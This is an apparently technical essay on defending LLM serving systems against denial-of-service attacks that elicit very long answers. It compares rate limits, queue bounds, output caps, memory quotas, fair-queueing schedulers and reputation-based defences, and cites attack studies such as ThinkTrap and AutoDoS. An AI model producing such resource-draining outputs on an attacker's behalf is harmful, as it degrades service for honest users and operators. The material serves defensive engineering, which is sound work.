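A common way to enforce a rate limit is a token bucket. Its "tokens" are permits, not pieces of text, so "credits" is a clearer word here. Each account has a bucket that gains credits at a steady rate until it is full. Every request costs credits, and the service refuses or delays a request that the account can't pay for. Over *t* minutes, an account can spend at most:

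bucket size + refill rate × *t*

If an account receives 10 request credits a minute and can hold up to 10, it can send 10 requests at once and up to 20 in the first minute. Over a longer period, it can average about 10 a minute.

The refill rate determines the sustained load, so the operator should compare it with the headroom. The bucket size determines the largest burst, which has to fit in the free cache. In the example, each GPU has space for four long requests at full size at once, so ten GPUs can absorb a burst of 40 if the load balancer spreads it evenly. Four attacking accounts with 10 credits each could send that many.

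If credits stand for memory-time, the number a request will use is unknown when it starts. The service can reserve enough credits for the longest possible answer and return the unused ones later. This is safe, but an ordinary request that permits 8,192 output tokens would tie up 230 times as many credits as it needs.

Alternatively, the service can deduct each step from the account's balance as it happens and let the balance fall below zero. An account with a negative balance can't start another request until the balance recovers. The deficit can't exceed what the account's running requests may use, which is about 75 million token-steps for two of the long requests. An operator that uses this method should therefore limit simultaneous requests too.

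### Queue length and deadlines

A request that starts after its user has given up wastes GPU time. The queue should therefore be short enough for every admitted request to start before its deadline:

waiting places < deadline × requests completed per second

The 100-slot service completes 10 ordinary requests per second, but only 6.2 per second during the attack with 9 long requests a minute. At the lower rate, a 60-second deadline allows about 370 waiting places. A queue of 600 would meet the deadline at the normal rate, but during the attack its last request would wait 97 seconds.

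The operator should set the rate limit to the completion rate during the worst attack it plans for, minus a generous margin. In the retry experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a limit without this margin restored service in only half of the runs. A shorter queue turns away more people during brief bursts, but they learn at once that they need to try later.

### One waiting request per client

A short queue keeps waits down but doesn't stop one client from taking most of the places. *A Practical System for Guaranteed Access in the Presence of DDoS Attacks* (Kung, Lee and colleagues, 2015) starts from the rule that each client of a website may have only one request in the queue. If there are N clients and the server processes R requests per second in order of arrival, no request waits longer than N/R seconds.

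The rule needs a queue with room for every client. Kung and colleagues designed a filter that avoids the need for such a large queue by giving each client it turns away a signed timestamp, called a raincheck. The client shows the raincheck when it tries again, and the server gives priority to the client that has waited longest. The signature prevents clients from forging an earlier time, and the server accepts only one request per client in each period. The server can therefore keep a short queue without losing track of whose turn it is.

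In simulations, 10,000 legitimate clients competed with 10,000 to 200,000 bots for a server that processed 200 requests per second. The longest waits were much shorter with rainchecks than without protection, and also shorter than when clients had to solve computational puzzles.

The bound still grows with the number of attackers. Under the simple rule, it is 50 seconds for the legitimate clients alone and 17.5 minutes when 200,000 bots join them. The simulations also gave every request the same average processing time, but in an attack on a language model, average times would differ between requests. Suppose 1,000 clients each have one request waiting at the 100-slot service. If every request takes 10 seconds, the last one waits up to 100 seconds, not counting work already in progress. If 100 of the clients send 300-second requests instead, the maximum wait rises to 390 seconds.

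The rule also depends on identities that an attacker can't easily forge or multiply. Kung and colleagues suggest logins, tests that distinguish people from software, IP addresses or a combination. An address alone is a poor choice because many honest users may share one, and the rule would let only one of them wait at a time.

### Output caps

A maximum answer length reduces the work in each attack request. In the ten-GPU example, halving the maximum from 8,192 tokens to 4,096 raises the critical rate from 17 requests a minute to about 60. The attacker then needs seven accounts instead of two.

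*ThinkTrap* reports less encouraging results for output limits. On a server with four consumer GPUs receiving 10 attack requests a minute, only the limit of 128 tokens kept performance stable. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, which Li and colleagues consider reasonable, the server performed almost as badly as with no output limit. They conclude that a limit strict enough to stop the attack would make the service unacceptable to users.

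That conclusion depends heavily on the server. Ten 1,024-token answers a minute add up to 171 tokens per second, roughly four to eight times the estimated capacity of this server. One A100 in the memory-time example could handle about 60 such requests a minute on top of its legitimate traffic. A moderate cap is therefore more useful on a service with spare capacity than on one that a few ordinary answers would overload.

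### Memory quotas

A quota limits how much of the KV cache one customer can hold at once. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* recommends quotas low enough that no single customer can fill the cache, but reports no test of them. Its attack experiments used vLLM's default configuration, which had no such quota.

With several attackers, the condition becomes:

attacking customers × quota per customer < free cache

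The ten GPUs have about 393,000 tokens of cache free on average. If each customer has a quota of 17,408 tokens, enough for two of the long requests at full size, about 22 attacking customers fit in that space. Unlike a limit on requests per minute, the quota also limits bursts, because it caps the tokens a customer can hold at any moment.

Quotas can severely restrict customers with long documents. Under this quota, a 16,000-token prompt leaves room for an answer of only about 1,400 tokens. The operator also has to decide what happens when a running request reaches the quota. Stopping the request wastes the work already done, and pausing it in GPU memory doesn't free any space. Attack requests that stay within their quotas still slow decoding for everyone.

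### Letting small requests pass

The scheduler can reduce head-of-line blocking by skipping a request that doesn't fit in memory and starting smaller ones behind it. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* predicts that this would remove most of the blocking but doesn't test it.

The risk is that a large request never starts. On the GPU from the memory-time example, a request with an 8,192-token prompt could start after about a second if the scheduler reserved all newly freed memory for it, but it may wait indefinitely if small requests keep taking that memory. The operator can avoid this by letting small requests pass only for a fixed time, after which the scheduler reserves memory for the large request. An honest user with a long prompt then waits longer than before, but not forever. The rule helps small requests only when some memory is free, so it does little once long answers fill the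 cache.

### Fair queueing by tokens served

Customers differ in how many requests they send and how long those requests are. Sheng and colleagues propose to share a server between them according to the tokens it has processed for each. Their scheduler, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), keeps a running count for every client and works as follows:

1. When memory is free, it picks the waiting client with the lowest count and takes that client's oldest request. If the request fits, it starts. If not, the scheduler stops admitting requests for the moment.
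2. When a request starts, the scheduler adds its prompt tokens to the client's count, multiplied by a weight w_p.
3. After each decode step, it adds a weight w_q for every new output token. This weight is normally larger, since output tokens cost more to process.
4. When a client with nothing in the queue sends a request, the scheduler raises its count to the lowest count among the clients already waiting, unless it is higher already.

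In the third step, the scheduler adds tokens to a client's count only as the model produces them, so it doesn't need to know the answer's length in advance. The fourth step prevents clients from saving up priority while they are inactive. Without it, an attacker could send nothing for a day and then be served ahead of everyone else until its count caught up.

Sheng and colleagues prove a guarantee for any two clients that both have requests waiting throughout some period. The difference between the service they receive is at most:

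2 × max(w_p × longest prompt, w_q × M)

Here M is the number of tokens that fit in the running batch. The bound doesn't depend on how long the period lasts or how many requests each client sends, so a client can't gain a growing advantage by sending more requests. The paper also proves that no scheduler that uses all available memory and never interrupts a running request can guarantee a difference smaller than w_q × M. When output tokens dominate the bound, VTC's guarantee is therefore within a factor of two of the best possible for such schedulers.

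A second guarantee covers a client with nothing waiting or running. Its next request starts within:

2 × (number of clients − 1) × max(w_p × longest prompt, w_q × M) / lowest service rate

This bound can be very long during an attack. Suppose M is 131,000 tokens, w_p is 1 and w_q is 2. If long answers fill the cache, about 28 requests run at once and the GPU generates roughly 760 output tokens per second, or about 1,500 weighted tokens. The bound is then almost six minutes with one other client and more than 50 minutes with nine others. These are worst cases, but fair queueing alone may not protect a newcomer, because VTC lets an attacker use an idle GPU and the newcomer then has to wait for the attacker's requests to finish. Sheng and colleagues note that restricting each client's memory would tighten the first guarantee but could leave some capacity unused.

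Clients with equal shares of tokens can also use very different amounts of memory. With the same weights, the long attack request counts 16.5 times as much as an ordinary one but needs 230 times the memory-time. An attacker with an equal share of tokens would therefore receive about 14 times as much memory-time as an ordinary client. VTC can measure usage in other ways, so an operator could use memory-time instead. At each decode step, the client's count would rise by the number of tokens its requests hold in the cache.

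In one variant of VTC, the operator gives paying customers a larger weight so that they receive a larger share of service. Another variant adds a predicted answer length to the client's count at the start and corrects the count later. One version of this predicts the length by averaging the client's last five answers. Prediction should reduce typical differences in service between clients, but it doesn't change the worst case.

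### Tests of detection and scheduling

Li and colleagues tested two other defences on a server with eight Huawei Ascend 910B processors. The server ran a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and normally processed requests in order of arrival. It received 10 attack requests a minute.

The first defence stopped any answer in which sequences of four tokens recurred too often. The service collapsed after only several tens of attack requests. The attack's answers repeated ideas more than exact words, so the defence missed many of them. Checking every answer also lowered throughput even before the attack had built up.

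The second defence limited each request to a fixed number of tokens per turn, such as 1,024. When a request reached the limit, the scheduler saved its state and moved it behind the other waiting requests. This kept the service running during an attack by a single user, but long legitimate answers, such as solutions to mathematical problems, were often interrupted and took considerably longer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, an answer of 8,192 tokens would need eight turns.

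Li and colleagues describe this scheduler as following VTC, but the published VTC does not interrupt running requests. They are also inconsistent about what happens at the end of a turn. They write in one passage that the request returns to the queue, and in a later one that decoding ends once the request reaches a predefined limit. If the scheduler did end requests, the test measured the effect of an output cap as much as that of a scheduling rule.

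They also warn that the defence remains vulnerable to several attackers at once. The queueing models suggest the same. Taking turns lets short requests finish earlier but doesn't reduce the total work, so above the stability limit each request waits longer and longer for its next turn.

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines scheduling with a penalty for users whose requests look like attacks. After each request, the system compares the request's running time, GPU use, prompt length and answer length with those of past honest requests. Users with unusual requests lose reputation, which lowers their priority and their limit on answer length. When an answer exceeds that limit, the system makes the model more likely to end it.

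Tests of the system used six open models and three attacks that produce long answers, usually with 10 honest users who sent five requests each. In most tests, honest users completed requests at more than four times the rate they did under first-come, first-served scheduling, and more than twice the rate they did when users took turns. With two attackers and between 3 and 20 honest users, the system's relative advantage grew with the attackers' share of users and was largest with three honest users.

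With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model under the AutoDoS attack, serving users in turn instead of by reputation cut throughput for honest users by about two-thirds. Without the limits on answer length, the server took 3.6 times as long to process all the requests.

These gains are probably larger than a modern service would see. The tested system processed one request at a time, so a long answer delayed every request behind it. Modern services use continuous batching, which already removes much of that delay.

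The defence also sometimes slowed service for honest users. With no attack under way, the large Llama model took 4,750 seconds to process a set of honest requests in order of arrival and 7,916 seconds with the defence, a 40% drop in throughput. Most of the other models were slightly faster with the defence, and Zhang and colleagues describe performance as comparable overall.

On Mistral 7B, between 5% and 7% of the requests that the system flagged as attacks came from honest users. That share would probably be higher on a real service, where attacks make up a much smaller part of the traffic. An honest user who regularly needs long answers would be especially likely to lose reputation.

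### Three objections

An attacker with enough accounts can defeat any limit that applies to each account separately. Stricter limits only raise the number of accounts needed, from two to 386 in the table. The best response is to add limits that apply across accounts, such as one on all usage billed to the same organisation or payment method and another on all new accounts combined. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* acknowledges that spreading requests across accounts does not get around such shared limits.

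Suppose established customers use 60% of capacity and new accounts normally use 10%. If the operator allows all new accounts together to use at most 25%, an attack from any number of them raises utilisation to no more than 85%. This protects established customers, but honest new users have to share the 25% with the attacker. The rule also doesn't help if the attacker controls established accounts.

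A service can enforce a limit on work even though it doesn't know how long an answer will be when it admits the request. It can count tokens as it generates them, as VTC does. A maximum answer length and a limit on simultaneous requests then bound how far a customer can exceed its allowance, so the operator doesn't need to know the length of each answer in advance.

The objection about legitimate long tasks is harder to answer, because a long report for a paying customer takes the same GPU work as an attack answer of the same size. Li and colleagues regard output caps and limits per user as last resorts for this reason. An operator can reduce the harm to legitimate users by applying strict rules only when the service is busy. Kung and colleagues suggest leaving their filter off while utilisation is low, for example below 70%, and VTC restricts nobody while there is enough capacity for everyone.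 Customers who need long answers can also pay for a larger share of capacity, or accept a later deadline and run their tasks when traffic is light.

Rate limits and admission rules don't add capacity, so when the service is full, a rule that keeps short requests fast makes long ones slower. The operator can decide in advance how much delay customers with long tasks should accept, and use that delay to set their allowance.
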